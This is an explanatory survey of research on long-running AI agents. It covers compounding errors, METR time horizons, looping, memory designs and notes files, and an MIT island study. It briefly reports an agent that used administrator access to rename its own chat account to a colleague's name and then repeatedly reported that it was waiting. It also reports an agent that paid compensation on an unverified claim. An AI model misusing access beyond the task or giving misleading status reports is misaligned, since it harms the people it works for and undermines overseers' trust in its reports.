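One possible cause was the growing length of the history, and another was the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with fabricated ones containing a chosen share of mistakes, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no mistakes, so length did some harm, but accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes rose. Much larger models scored almost perfectly after a correct history, so length was much less of a problem for them, but they still did worse after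 a faulty one. This is probably because training teaches a model to continue a text plausibly, and another wrong answer is a plausible way to continue a transcript full of wrong answers.

Thinking models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show this effect. Qwen3's thinking versions were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not mention those answers. Removing old turns from the history also helped the ordinary models, but an agent may need those turns to know, for example, whom it has already emailed.

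Adding up numbers is very different from running an errand, and the set-up offered no tools that might have revealed a mistake. Many agents now run on thinking models, so this weakness probably matters less than it did. Still, the result shows that one error can make the next more likely, so the independence assumption can be too optimistic.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Counting steps is a workable way to measure the length of an arithmetic problem, but one agent may divide a software job into ten steps and another may divide the same job into two hundred. METR instead measured a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as how long people take to do the tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

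To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because each can be solved independently.

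Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. They attributed the gains mainly to greater reliability (a higher *p* in the terms above) and a better ability to adapt to mistakes (a higher *r*).

### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that the compounding argument could account for the shape of METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon, written T₅₀, is its half-life:

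P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

If an agent has an even chance of completing Monday's work, it has one chance in four of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the horizon for any other success rate *q*, set the formula equal to *q* and solve for *t*:

T(q) = T₅₀ × ln q / ln 0.5.

For 80% the factor is 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Multiplying 59 by 0.322 gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is close given how noisy the measurements were.

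Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, all of which an agent must get right, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also noted that people did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded on more than 20% at that length.

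### Where the half-life breaks down

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its current estimates, added Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. METR first estimated the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. From that 50% horizon, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. It also predicts a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks, compared with 80% on METR's fitted curve.

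A month later Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula that allows the failure rate to change as tasks get longer:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the scale and *k* the shape. When *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls over time, so an agent that survives the start becomes less likely to fail in each further minute. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Better models had a longer scale, but *k* did not clearly improve.

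In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that this probably overturned his constant hazard rate. The new formula raises the expected success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lowers it on shorter ones, but it still doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5's results. The 80% horizon is now 0.322^(1/k) times the 50% horizon, so a *k* of 0.6 gives 44 minutes. Matching the measured 27 minutes would require a *k* of about 0.48, closer to the human value. Ord had expected a value like that and was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other models.

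Part of the gap may be noise. METR has few tasks at any given length, and Ord warned against reading much into one model's results. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, which raised Opus 4.5's 50% horizon from 289 minutes to 320. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its estimates.

Tasks of the same length may also differ in difficulty. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 20 minutes on 30% of tasks, perhaps because they need a skill it lacks, and a half-life of ten hours on the other 70%. Its failure rate would be constant on every task, but its average success rate would be 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes, almost exactly the pattern METR measured. As tasks get longer, the agent would fail nearly all of the hard group, and its remaining successes would come from the easier group. So a falling failure rate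 in the combined data doesn't prove that the agent gets better at fixing its errors as it works. Ord raised this kind of mixture as a possibility in 2025.

METR's own data give some support to this explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every run had been a coin toss, all six would have agreed only about 3% of the time. So for many tasks, the result depended much more on whether GPT-5 could do the task at all than on luck at each step.

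The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes is near the top of this range, where a small change in measured success could move the horizon by many minutes.

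These disagreements matter a great deal for work that needs high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while Hamilton's formula with a *k* of 0.6 implies about 15 seconds. METR's S-shaped curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's formula, but Ord reports that it typically gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

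### METR's figures in 2026

By May 2026 METR's tasks had become too short for the best models. METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

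According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that call for judgement. Some abilities kept improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links the difference to training, because developers can automatically reward a model for working code or a correct proof, but not so easily for a good choice of research direction.

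METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when METR graded their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR also compares an agent with a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, rather than with an experienced employee. A model with a 16-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do two days of a professional's ordinary work, let alone two days of work on an open-ended goal such as raising money for charity.

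The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger complaint. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete in real research work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Staff may also have given newer agents harder jobs of the same length, so this doesn't settle how quickly the models themselves improved. It is still a good reason not to read METR's horizons as estimates for ordinary work. (Software projects that took agents several days belong to a later part of this history.)

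### Repeated actions

A time horizon shows how often agents fail on tasks of a given length, but not what happens during a run. One familiar failure is the repetitive loop, which stopped both Auto-GPT and METR's early agents. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a looping action as a step in which the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. Checking an inbox twice and finding a new message the second time doesn't count.

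Agents loop more often under compaction, where the scaffold replaces a long history with a summary so that it fits the context window. Chen, Singh and colleagues tested this on CodeGym, a set of tasks that agents solve through a series of tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history, 57.3% when the scaffold summarised any history longer than 4,096 tokens, and 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens. Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro looped less often, but its rate was 2.9 times as high in the runs that triggered compaction. Those runs were presumably also longer, which may account for some of the increase.

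To test whether missing records cause the repeats, the DeLoop team took 300 histories and deleted the agent's most recent tool call and its result from a copy of each. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the original histories and 48.8% with the edited copies.

Loss of information is only part of the problem, because the model often had the information it needed and didn't use it. Under compaction, a quarter of runs repeated a call that was still in the context word for word. Adding a list of every action already tried barely helped. When the scaffold blocked duplicate calls and returned the old result, the model still requested them in about as many tasks as before.

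DeLoop trains the model to use it. The method searches the agent's own runs for looping actions and pairs each one with the first later action that breaks the loop. Training then raises the probability of the loop-breaking action relative to the looping one, given the same history. Nobody has to label the data or check whether the agent completed its task. The table shows results before and after training, all with compaction.

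| Test and model | Runs with a loop, before (%) | After (%) | Tasks completed, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym, Qwen3-8B | 57.3 | 6.1 | 25.1 | 25.9 |
| CodeGym, Qwen3-32B | 38.5 | 12.9 | 37.7 | 44.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 55.2 | 27.6 | 37.3 | 38.1 |
| Open-AgentRL, Qwen3-8B | 79.0 | 73.5 | 43.9 | 45.5 |
| AppWorld, Qwen3-8B | 73.7 | 40.9 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3-8B | 96.5 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

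(The last four rows are for a version that also trained on loops from other kinds of task.)

Before training, runs with a loop failed 59.5% of the time on average across six models, compared with 33.4% for runs without one. Loops don't seem to have caused most of those failures, though. Training removed nearly all of Qwen3-8B's loops on CodeGym and cut the number of steps by two thirds (first row of the table), but the model completed hardly any more tasks, probably because it had been looping on tasks it couldn't do anyway. Qwen3-32B did gain about seven points, so loops seem to prevent a more capable model from completing some tasks that it otherwise could.

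### Where errors enter a run

Loops are easy to detect because a program can compare two tool calls, but a wrong belief is harder to trace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer.

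Wang and colleagues looked for the original error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the median run, the error occurred 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came after a further 67% of the run. Most of the errors were wrong decisions or invented facts about the task. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

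In terms of the earlier formula, *r* was zero in these runs. But the sample contains only failures, and most agents that repaired an early mistake would have succeeded and so been left out. The findings therefore describe unrepaired errors but don't measure how often agents repair them. A language model, Claude, did all the annotation. Independent human labels of the decisive mistake were available for 88 of the runs, and in 37 of these Claude placed the origin earlier than people had. This may be because Wang and colleagues wanted the earliest fault, while the human labellers wanted the step whose correction would have saved the run.

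A text search, which did not rely on Claude's judgement, found that 26 of 58 failed runs by one team of agents had ended when the model provider's content filter blocked the agent directing the others. The scaffold then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In most of their labels for these runs, human annotators blamed one of the other agents. Someone who saw only the wrong answer would naturally blame the model, without knowing that the run had crashed.

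### Drift from the usual path

The same agent often succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails on the next. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used this to separate ability from consistency. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 leading models attempted each of 108 tasks three times, using applications such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Of 2,286 combinations of model and task, 65.0% failed all three times, 12.5% succeeded all three times, and the other 22.5% had mixed results.

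Within the mixed group, Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. For each task, he listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other companies' models. He then scored each run by dividing the number of tools it shared with the list by the number of different tools in the run and the list combined. Successful runs scored an average of 0.06 higher than failed ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

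Lee found no reliable sign of this small gap in the first half of a run, and a clear difference only after about three quarters. After one call to a tool outside the usual list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. This resembles Sinha and colleagues' finding that errors lead to more errors, but Lee's evidence comes from realistic tasks.

Lee argues that drifting from the usual path causes failure. His comparison rules out differences in the model or the task, but it can't rule out an earlier, hidden mistake that causes both the unusual tool calls and the failure. For example, an agent that misreads a date in a spreadsheet may later open several unexpected applications to make sense of the results. A hidden mistake would also explain why drift appears late in Lee's runs while faults appear early in Wang and colleagues' runs, because a list of tools doesn't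 show whether the agent used them on the right file or wrote to the right person.

Even if drift is only a symptom, it may be a useful warning. Lee estimates that if a monitor checked runs at the three-quarter mark and restarted the third that had strayed furthest, the success rate of those restarted runs would rise by 8.8 percentage points. A restart gives a capable agent another chance, but does little for the 65% of combinations that failed every time. It also doesn't undo changes the agent has already made to its surroundings. In the simulated company, the administrator's account would still be named Alex Turner when the new run began.

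## From 2023: how agents were given memory, and what it changed

An agent needs persistent memory to use on Friday what it learned on Monday, and developers have tried several designs since 2023. The designs differ in what the scaffold stores, when the stored text is returned to the model, and whether the scaffold or the model decides. Their failures are easy to overlook because a missing memory rarely produces an error message.

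### Vector search

Auto-GPT's optional vector database was an early example of the simplest design, in which the scaffold fetches the stored texts with the closest embeddings before each call. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *From Individual to Society* (2024), a survey of simulations run with language-model agents, says vector databases make storing and retrieving memories more effective. The scaffold runs the search every time, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to search.

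The weakness of searching by similarity is that similar texts aren't always useful. Suppose the agent looking for a room in Leeds stores "the hall is free on the 21st" on Monday and "the hall has withdrawn the 21st" on Wednesday. Both are about the same hall and date, so a search may score them almost equally, and the score doesn't show which is current. The search may also miss a standing rule such as "ask the user before paying a deposit" if the text it is matching against is about projectors.

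### The memory stream of Generative Agents

Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, scored memories by age and importance as well as by similarity. They filled a small simulated village with 25 characters, each of them an agent running on GPT-3.5. Whatever a character saw or did became a line of text in its memory stream, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries", with the time of the event and the time when the scaffold last retrieved it. To choose what a character should remember at a given moment, the scaffold computed a score for every line:

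score = recency + importance + relevance.

Recency is 0.995^h, where *h* is the number of game hours since the memory was last retrieved. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory is new. For example, it gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. The scaffold rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, adds the three together, and puts as many of the top-scoring memories into the prompt as will fit.

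The rescaling has a large effect. At a decay factor of 0.995 an hour, a memory takes almost six days to lose half its recency, and it loses only 21% over the two days that the simulation lasted. But rescaling stretches the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1, so the memory that has gone longest without retrieval scores 0 and the most recently retrieved scores 1. An event from the first morning then has to score a whole point higher on importance and relevance combined to outrank something from a minute ago. The general formula gives each term a weight, and Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on testing agents' memory, reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

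The stream also contained reflections, which were conclusions the model drew from the character's memories. Whenever the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, roughly two or three times a game day, the scaffold showed the model the character's last 100 memories and asked for the three most salient questions that could be answered from them. The scaffold then retrieved memories relevant to each question and asked the model for insights, along with the numbers of the supporting memories. The insights went back into the stream, where later reflections could build on them.

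A character named Klaus, without reflections, chose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, the neighbour he met most often but only in passing. With reflections, his memory stream included his passion for research, and he chose Maria, who shared it.

After two game days, Park and colleagues tested the parts of the design by interviewing the characters with some kinds of memory switched off. They then asked 100 people to rank the answers by believability, and converted the ranks into ratings with a method related to the chess rating system.

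| What the answers drew on | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| A crowdworker playing the character | 22.95 |
| None of the three | 21.21 |

About half of the gain came from the plain record of events, and reflections added more than plans did. The difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant. The results may understate the value of memory, because every version answered questions about a life simulated with the full design. But believability is a lenient measure, since an answer can be convincing and wrong. The crowdworkers were also not expert actors.

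The interviews also revealed typical failures. A character named Tom said he wasn't sure there was a Valentine's Day party, but that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party. The scaffold had retrieved his plan for the party but not his memory of hearing about it. Isabella correctly recalled that Sam was running for mayor, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. One character said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, a detail that came from the model's training rather than from the village.

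Twelve agents heard about Isabella's party and five turned up. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited other commitments. The other four said in interviews that they were interested, but they had made no plan to go. In these four cases, the information was in memory but did not affect what the agent did.

### Voyager's library of code

An agent can also store programs. *Voyager* (2023) is an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by having GPT-4 write code. One call to the model proposes the next task, such as making a stone pickaxe, and another writes a program for it. The game runs the program, and any error messages and game feedback go back into the prompt for another attempt. A separate call then judges whether the task succeeded. If it did, the scaffold saves the program in a skill library with a short description. For later tasks, it fetches the programs whose descriptions best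 match the task, and new programs can call old ones.

The Voyager team removed six parts of the agent one at a time to see what each contributed. Without the skill library, the agent kept discovering new items at first but tended to level off in the later stages, when tasks depend on many earlier ones. Removing the success check or choosing tasks in a random order sharply reduced the number of discoveries. So the library was useful largely because the tasks came in a sensible order and the success check kept bad programs out.

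A program is more exact than a written description of how to do something, and the agent can rerun it without reasoning through the task again. But if the success check is wrong, the scaffold saves a faulty program as a skill, and later programs that use it will have the same fault. This limits where the design applies. The check is fairly easy in Minecraft, because a pickaxe is either in the inventory or not. An agent raising money for charity has no equally clear way to tell which of its past emails are worth saving for reuse.

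### MemGPT's paging

In the stream and the skill library, the scaffold selects what to retrieve. In *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), the model does this instead. The design borrows virtual memory from operating systems, which let a program use more memory than the computer has by moving data between fast memory and disk as the program needs it. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the fast memory.

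The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemGPT's three tiers of memory. The main context holds the instructions, recent messages and the records in current use. "Recall storage" is a searchable database of all past messages, and "archival storage" holds documents and long-term knowledge in a vector index. The model moves text between them through tool calls such as `archival_memory_search` and `core_memory_append`. For example, if a user mentions "the hall we discussed in March", the model can search the archive, read the result and answer. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares the search to an interrupt in an operating system, because control passes to the memory manager until the information arrives. MemGPT later became a commercial platform called Letta.

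A model can search its archive for a fact only if something in its context hints that the fact is there. The survey calls the resulting failure to search "memory blindness". If the archive records that the hall's manager wants bookings by phone, but nothing in the context hints at this, the model will write an email. The survey also notes that this mistake leaves no trace in the logs, because the agent just gives a slightly worse response. An ordinary operating system doesn't have this problem, because when a program requests missing data, the system fetches it automatically.

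### Compaction and notes files

Compaction, which replaces the old history with a summary, is the simplest way to keep an agent going when its context window fills up. The summary stays in the context, so no retrieval step can fail. But the model has to write it before anyone knows which details will matter. Park and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to fit all of Isabella's experiences into one summary. Asked what she was passionate about, she gave a vague answer about collaborations and keeping the café clean, whereas with retrieval she talked about making people feel welcome.

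Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, just as small error rates compound over many steps. A detail with a 95% chance of surviving each compaction has about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

Current coding agents supplement compaction with files of notes, which they read and write with their ordinary file tools. A typical file records the commands that work, the user's preferences and progress on the job, and the scaffold loads it at the start of each session. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* links these files, often named CLAUDE.md after Anthropic's model, to the principle that an agent should manage its own memory. Unlike a summary, a note keeps its exact wording until the agent edits it. But a mistaken note also persists, and the scaffold reloads it every session as if it were fact.

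### Thirty hours on an island

An experiment at MIT shows how much an agent can learn through notes alone. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents for thirty hours each on separate copies of a simulated island, with no task, score or reward. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire. The agents received the position and shape of every object as text, without images. They could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw objects.

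Every hour the scaffold emptied the agent's context and returned the island to its original state, keeping only a folder of files. In this folder the agent kept a log of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs it had written. In each new session, the agent's context started with the whole knowledge file and a one-line summary of each logged event, and the agent could open the log for details. Cloos and colleagues chose hourly resets because agents that relied on compaction alone became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idle loops.

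The agents received some prompting. A file called SOUL.md described them as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The model often ended its turn as if it had finished, and each time the scaffold automatically replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Five minutes before each reset, the agent received another message telling it to update its notes.

Under these conditions the agents climbed, built towers, drew patterns with the cubes, and played versions of basketball and bowling. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire. The agents all started from the same state, but their histories diverged. Agent 12 drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list of past works every time to avoid repeating a shape. Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour meets several classical criteria for play, including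 self-imposed rules and repetition with variation. They leave open whether the agents experience anything.

The agents also went idle at times, some more than others. In its seventeenth hour, agent 9 finished a spiral of cubes, wrote that it was resting on the edge of its galaxy, and answered a series of automatic prompts with a single full stop. Because the prompts kept arriving, the experiment can't show how long an agent would have stayed active without them.

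The instruction to be curious seems to have mattered less. Five more agents ran without SOUL.md and with a much shorter system prompt, and Cloos and colleagues saw no clear difference in the range of their activities. These agents still received the templates for the memory files, however, and the main template had instructions to separate verified facts from hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute each one, which is some encouragement to experiment. The choice of model and coding assistant made a bigger difference. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex and five using Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code took up far fewer activities, and the Codex agents spent more of their time tidying files or resting.

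### Testing the notes

Cloos and colleagues then gave each of the thirteen agents four goals it had never been assigned, with one hour and a fresh copy of the island for each goal. For comparison, they gave the same goals to thirteen agents with blank memory files. Both groups used the same model with the same weights (the numbers that training sets), so any advantage had to come from the files.

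| Goal | With notes from 30 hours | With blank files |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores, though two agents reached only 4 blocks | Similar scores; every agent got above 4 blocks |

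The first goal depends on a hidden feature of the island. Twelve cubes are enough for two towers of five, but throwing the rock hard enough produces more cubes. Almost all of the thirteen had discovered this during their thirty hours. One agent with blank files found it too. It built two towers, declared that this was the maximum possible with twelve blocks, and kept exploring. It then noticed an unfamiliar block near the rock and ended up with five towers.

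To find out which notes mattered, Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of one technique or belief from an agent's notes, then compared the edited and original versions over five one-hour runs on each goal.

Agent 2 lost its notes on making cubes with the rock. Its average fell from six towers to two, the number the original cubes allow, and its scores on the other three goals did not change. This is strong evidence that the extra towers came from the written technique and not from a general effect of having a longer file.

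The deletion helped agent 7, whose score for the tallest tower rose significantly. Its notes had contained the false belief that placing blocks by hand was unreliable and that it should build towers by throwing them.

The result for agent 1 was mixed. It had learned to throw blocks in mid-jump, which sends them much higher because a thrown block inherits the jumper's speed. Six agents found this trick, which the island's designers hadn't known about because a coding model had added the rule while writing the simulator. Without its notes on the trick, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the Spire, but it got more objects onto the Spire in the second test, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them. So even a correct note can lead an agent to use a good technique for the wrong task.

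These three agents were selected for the purpose, and five runs with the same notes are not five independent cases of learning. However, the effects were large and specific, and they are consistent with the behaviour of agents whose notes nobody edited. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that jumping lifted it by only about two centimetres on the island's scale, and advised its future self that climbing was "a dead end" and not worth the time. Jumping does work, and the other twelve agents recorded how to combine it with moving to reach the platforms. Agent 12 never reached one, either in its thirty hours or in the tests, because its note discouraged the experiment that would have corrected it.

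Other agents did catch their own errors. Agent 10 wrote in its log that it had juggled two blocks for ten perfect cycles, and built a monument to the achievement. Later in the same hour it tried fifty cycles and finished in 2.4 seconds, less than the roughly 2.6 seconds a single throw takes to go up and come down. The agent worked out that it had been grabbing the blocks just after releasing them, cancelled the record and started over with a stricter rule. It found the mistake because it had repeated the activity and measured the result.

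### Reminders from a second model

A model may not act on a correct note even when the note is in its context window. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "behavioral state decay" in *Remember When It Matters*. For example, an agent reads a requirement early in a task and violates it an hour later, or sees a command fail and tries nearly the same one again. The agents in the DeLoop experiments repeated calls that were still in their context, which looks like the same problem.

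Wu and colleagues at Meta added a second model that only manages memory. At every step, this memory agent reads the task, the last eight messages and its own bank of notes. It first updates the bank, saving facts about the task in one part and past attempts with their outcomes in another. It then either writes a short reminder for the acting agent's next call or sends nothing.

In one test, a customer of a simulated airline claimed to have Gold status, although the records showed an ordinary member. Working without the memory agent, the acting agent believed the claim and paid compensation. When the memory agent was running, it reminded the acting agent to rely on verified records, in time to prevent the payment.

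The memory agent was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the acting agent was either the same model or the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench consists of conversations with simulated customers.

| Test | Acting model | Success alone (%) | With the memory agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6 | 45.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Opus 4.6 | 43.5 | 45.9 |
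| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0 | 61.8 |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Opus 4.6 | 66.2 | 68.7 |

Sonnet gained seven tasks on Terminal-Bench and Opus gained two. Part of Sonnet's gain may have come from having a stronger model look over its shoulder. Wu and colleagues' own comparisons on τ²-Bench make this more likely. Converted from percentages into numbers of tasks, they look like this:

| What Sonnet 4.5 received | Tasks completed, of 278 |
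|---|---|
| No help | 153 |
| The entire memory bank at every step | 163 |
| Search results from Mem0, a general-purpose memory system | 169 |
| Reminders from a second model without a memory bank | 169 |
| Reminders from the memory agent when it saw a need | 170 |
| Reminders from the memory agent at every step | 171 |

The last four rows are practically equal. The main results imply 172 for the set-up that scored 170 here, so a difference of one or two is not meaningful. Wu and colleagues conclude that selective reminders work best, based on an average that counts the three kinds of customer service equally. This is weak evidence, because the lead comes mainly from the airline tasks, where the agent completed 39 of 50 with selective reminders, 36 with constant reminders and 31 with reminders but no bank. The figures are somewhat better evidence that a short reminder helps more than pasting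 in all the notes.

The method also depends on the memory agent choosing well when to give a reminder. Some reminders presented guesses as facts or raised needless concerns. When Wu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, as the memory agent for a different acting model, results on a separate set of command-line tasks got slightly worse. After training on such tasks, Qwen3.5-27B became helpful, and on Terminal-Bench it raised the acting model's success rate from 37.6% to 41.1%, a gain of three completed tasks.

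### Whether notes can replace learning

None of these designs changes the model's weights. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, that this is a basic obstacle to using language models as employees. People become valuable at work over months, by building up context, noticing their own small failures and practising. A model with fixed weights has the same abilities on its hundredth day of work as on its first, along with some stored text.

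Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and having the next pupil play from written notes on what went wrong. No one would learn to play that way, however good the notes became. Much of the knowledge needed for software engineering is already text, and he expects summaries to be brittle in other fields. The alternative would be continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as it gains experience, but researchers don't yet have a reliable way to do this.

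The opposing view is that longer context windows and better notes may be enough. A trained model already has most of the general skills that a new employee brings, so what it still has to learn about a particular job may fit into text. A larger window could hold the original record instead of a lossy summary, which would remove part of Patel's objection. Cloos and colleagues describe a fast-growing body of research on agents that build up notes, prompts and libraries of skills. Notes are also practical because people can read and correct them, whereas nobody can search a model's weights for a sentence. The team removed agent 7's false belief by deleting some lines from its notes.

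The disagreement is largely about how much of what a worker learns can be written down, and whether a model that reads it can then do the work. On the island, the agents could often write down what they learned, and a model that read it could often do the work. They even wrote down things a person would learn by feel. To climb one of the high platforms, agent 9 had to jump and then start moving about 0.12 seconds later, and it recorded the delay as a number.

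But the island was well suited to notes. Every observation and command was text, so any technique could be written down exactly. That isn't true of a saxophonist's breath control, or perhaps of a sense of which donors will find an email pushy. The agents were also tested on the same island where they had made their notes, so the tests don't show whether they had learned anything that would help them elsewhere. The study also didn't include an agent whose weights changed with experience, which is the comparison needed to settle the dispute.

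Thirty hours is also short compared with the months Patel has in mind. The agents' files grew at a roughly constant rate and the agents rarely deleted anything, so a knowledge file that the scaffold loads in full would eventually leave too little room for the work. Cloos and colleagues compared blank files only with files from the thirtieth hour, so it is unclear whether the last ten hours of notes made the agents any better or only gave them more to read.

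## 2025 to 2026: agents with their own computers and open-ended assignments

On the MIT island, agents observed and acted only through text. Most software is built for people using a screen, mouse and keyboard, and many websites offer no other way to open an account or list a product for sale. An agent can operate such software through computer use, in which the scaffold sends the model screenshots and carries out the clicks and keystrokes the model specifies.

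In April 2025 Sage, a non-profit, gave four language models a computer each and told them to raise money for charity. The project, called the AI Village, has run every weekday since. The agents received new goals every few weeks at first, and now usually receive them every Monday. Anyone can watch, and the project's logs are probably the fullest public record of agents working on open-ended goals.

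### Computer use, one click at a time

The AI Village's FAQ describes the usual agent loop with screenshots added. The model receives the latest screenshot with its prompt and chooses an action from a list, such as typing text or clicking at specific coordinates. The Village's server performs the action on the agent's computer, takes another screenshot and calls the model again.

Operating a computer through its screen takes many more steps than using a direct software interface. With an email tool like the one in the Leeds errand, the model supplies the address, subject and message in one tool call. On Gmail's web page, it has to click "Compose", click and then type in each of the three fields, and click "Send", for a total of eight actions, each with a new screenshot to interpret. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile page on the site that hosts the Village, lists 358,414 computer actions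 in 2,038 active hours for that Google model, or one about every 20 seconds. At that pace, the email would take nearly three minutes.

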